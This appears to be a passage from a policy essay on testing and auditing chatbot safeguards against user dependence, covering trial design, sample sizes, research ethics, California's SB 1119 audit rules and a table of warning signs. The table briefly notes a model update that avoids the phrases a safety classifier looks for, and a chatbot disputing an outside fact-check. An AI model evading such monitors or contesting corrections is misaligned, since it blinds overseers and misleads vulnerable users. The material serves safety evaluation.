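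The company should start with 1% of users for two weeks and look only for serious failures, such as people locked out during a crisis. If it finds none, it can expand the trial and run it for at least twelve weeks, because dependence may take months to develop, although Brooks's episode took three weeks. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who evaded the cap or left, since dropping them would make the cap look more effective than it is.

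Minutes of use would be a bad main outcome, because a cap reduces them almost by definition. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants' reports suggested that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. With a cap, someone might have shorter sessions but open the app twice as often. Better outcomes include:

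- **Sleep**, from a short diary or, with permission, a wearable device. Message times show only when someone was awake and chatting.
- **Contact with people**, such as hours spent with friends and family in the past week.
- **Dependence**, from a questionnaire and a direct question, because existing scales didn't match what participants in the young adult study reported about themselves.
- **Belief in specific claims.** At the start, users write down the most important thing they have discovered with the chatbot and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rate it again at the end, and someone who doesn't know which group they were in judges whether the claim is true.
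- **Moves to other apps**, from a question about total chatbot use, or from a browser extension that some participants agree to install.
- **Harm from the safeguard**, such as distress after a lockout or lost work.

The company should publish its plan and choose one main outcome in advance. If it tested six unrelated outcomes and the safeguard did nothing, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

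A trial should also check whether the safeguards make chats worse for ordinary users. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, it found no meaningful difference in people's preference for replies written with and without the summaries. This supports using the summaries for everyone, though it doesn't show how much they help someone at risk.

### How many users a trial needs

Suppose the main outcome is the share of users who show heightened attachment in a given week, which OpenAI put at 0.15%. The company hopes that the cap will cut this by a fifth, to 0.12%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the cap does nothing. The standard formula for the number of users in each of two equal groups is

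n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0012, n is about 235,000, or 470,000 users in all. The four-group design needs no more than this if the cap and the clearing don't affect each other's results, because half of all users get each one.

No university can recruit that many people by itself. The OpenAI and MIT research described earlier included a trial with 981 people and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. At a rate of 0.15%, the trial would include one or two unusually attached people and the survey about six.

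The figure of 235,000 also assumes that the company can identify attached users without error. The classifier from the earlier example, which finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users, would flag 1.13% of users without the cap and 1.11% with it. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2.4 million users per group.

A trial can be much smaller if it recruits people who are more likely to be dependent. The table uses the earlier example, in which the heaviest tenth of users includes half of all dependent users, and assumes that the safeguard always cuts the rate of dependence by a fifth.

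| Who takes part | Rate without and with the safeguard | Users per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weekly users | 0.15% and 0.12% | 235,000 |
| The heaviest tenth of users | 0.75% and 0.60% | 47,000 |
| People in the heaviest tenth whom the classifier has flagged | 40% and 32% | 560 |

A university could run a trial with 1,120 people and interview each of them, so the result wouldn't depend on the classifier. But the university would need the operator to find the participants, and the trial wouldn't measure how the cap affects everyone else.

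### Trials with people at risk

Testing a session limit on dependent users is ethically difficult because the limit might hurt them. One teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described a panic attack after waking to find the companion site unavailable. Leaving people without a limit might hurt them too, and as long as nobody knows which is worse, a randomised trial is easier to justify than choosing either for everyone.

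In any such trial, both groups should keep access to crisis lines, and nobody should get a more flattering chatbot for comparison. The session limit should take effect gradually, with a warning. A board outside the company should review the results on fixed dates and stop the trial if crises increase in either group. If the safeguard helps, the comparison group can get it after twelve weeks.

Companies run ordinary A/B tests without asking users, but a trial that locks vulnerable people out of a companion should require consent. Someone who is delusional may be unable to give it, so researchers could ask people with a history of psychosis or mania while they are well. Researchers could also recruit people who already want to cut down. Some users in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* had deliberately quit after noticing that chatbots were harming them.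 Volunteers who want to cut down would probably respond better to a limit than people who see no problem with their use.

Outside researchers also need access to trial data, or the public will have only the company's word for the result. They don't need to see conversations, because they could send the company a program that calculates the agreed results on the company's servers and returns only totals. Users can also donate exported chats to researchers, as *DelusionEval*'s participants did.

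### What SB 1119 lets an auditor check

In July 2026, the version of California's SB 1119 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required annual audits. Full reports would go to the state's attorney general, who would publish a yearly overview, and qualified researchers would be able to study anonymised, aggregated audit data. The Senate Committee on Appropriations (2026) had warned that the overview would bring "major costs annually". The final law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, contains neither the overview nor the researchers' access.

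Three testing duties remain. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, document how it evaluated each kind of harm, and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. That decision should be hard to justify, because benchmarks like *DelusionEval* and *CoMPASS* test models on their own, not finished chatbots, and none of the characters in *CoMPASS* is a child.

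By January 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features. A useful test would be to give parents five minutes to change the two-hour limit and count how many succeed.

Independent audits must start by January 2029 and repeat every two years, with an extra one before any substantial update that the operator's own assessment rates as riskier. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companion apps. The Senate committee cites an estimate that there are more than 100 such apps worldwide.

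SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill about AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that this bill became law on 9 September, so the version that should apply is the one that relies on it for detailed rules on auditors' independence. From January 2029, only registered auditors who follow those rules may do the audits. The first audits are due by the same date, so an operator could have its first one done in 2028 by an unregistered firm.

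*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's lead author, promises audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General", but operators only have to submit a summary. The attorney general can ask for the full report only for cause, must keep it confidential and may receive it with trade secrets removed. The public gets a "high-level summary" on the operator's website.

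With a child's test account, an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the chat locks after an hour, that switching characters doesn't reset the daily total and that memory is off. The auditor can then use server logs to check whether the same holds for real accounts. If the lock worked every time in a random sample of 300 days on which a child reached the limit, the true failure rate is very probably below 1%.

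It is harder to establish whether children are better off, because compliance with the law mainly depends on whether the operator has set up suitable policies and followed them. But the auditor's report must also document how the operator tested whether its protective measures work. An auditor could use this requirement to ask for the results of a field trial, and to report if there was none.

After July 2027, a company can't run a trial in California that leaves some children without default limits. It could still compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, for whom the limits are no longer required. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in sleep or dependence at 18 would probably come from the limits or the other protections that end on the same day.

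### Signs that a safeguard is failing

A safety team or an auditor can spot many failures in the logs between trials, mostly without reading conversations.

| Safeguard | Warning sign | Likely problem | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session limit | Many sessions end just under the cap and restart minutes later | The idle gap is too short | Total hours per day |
| Session limit | New accounts appear on the same device soon after a lockout | Users are evading the cap | Hours per device, or a user survey |
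| Session limit | Messages to support about distress rise after lockouts | The ending is too abrupt, or the crisis exemption doesn't work | Lockouts that followed a mention of self-harm |
| Break reminder | Almost everyone dismisses it within a second | Users no longer read it | Whether use differs from that of a group without reminders |
| Escalation trigger | Flags lead to no action | Nothing connects the detector to a response, or reviewers are overloaded | Time from flag to response |
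| Escalation trigger | Flags drop sharply after a model update | The model now avoids the phrases that the classifier looks for | A fresh sample that people have labelled |
| Escalation trigger | The same person gets the same helpline number again and again | The ladder has only one rung | What happens after the third referral |
| Outside check | Users never open the results | The notice is easy to miss, or appears too often | Whether users act on the claim anyway |
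| Outside check | Nearly every claim passes | The company has made the checker too lenient, or the first chatbot supplies the wording | Known false claims planted by an auditor |
| Outside check | The chatbot disputes the result in its next reply | The old context is still in use | Replies sent just after a negative result |
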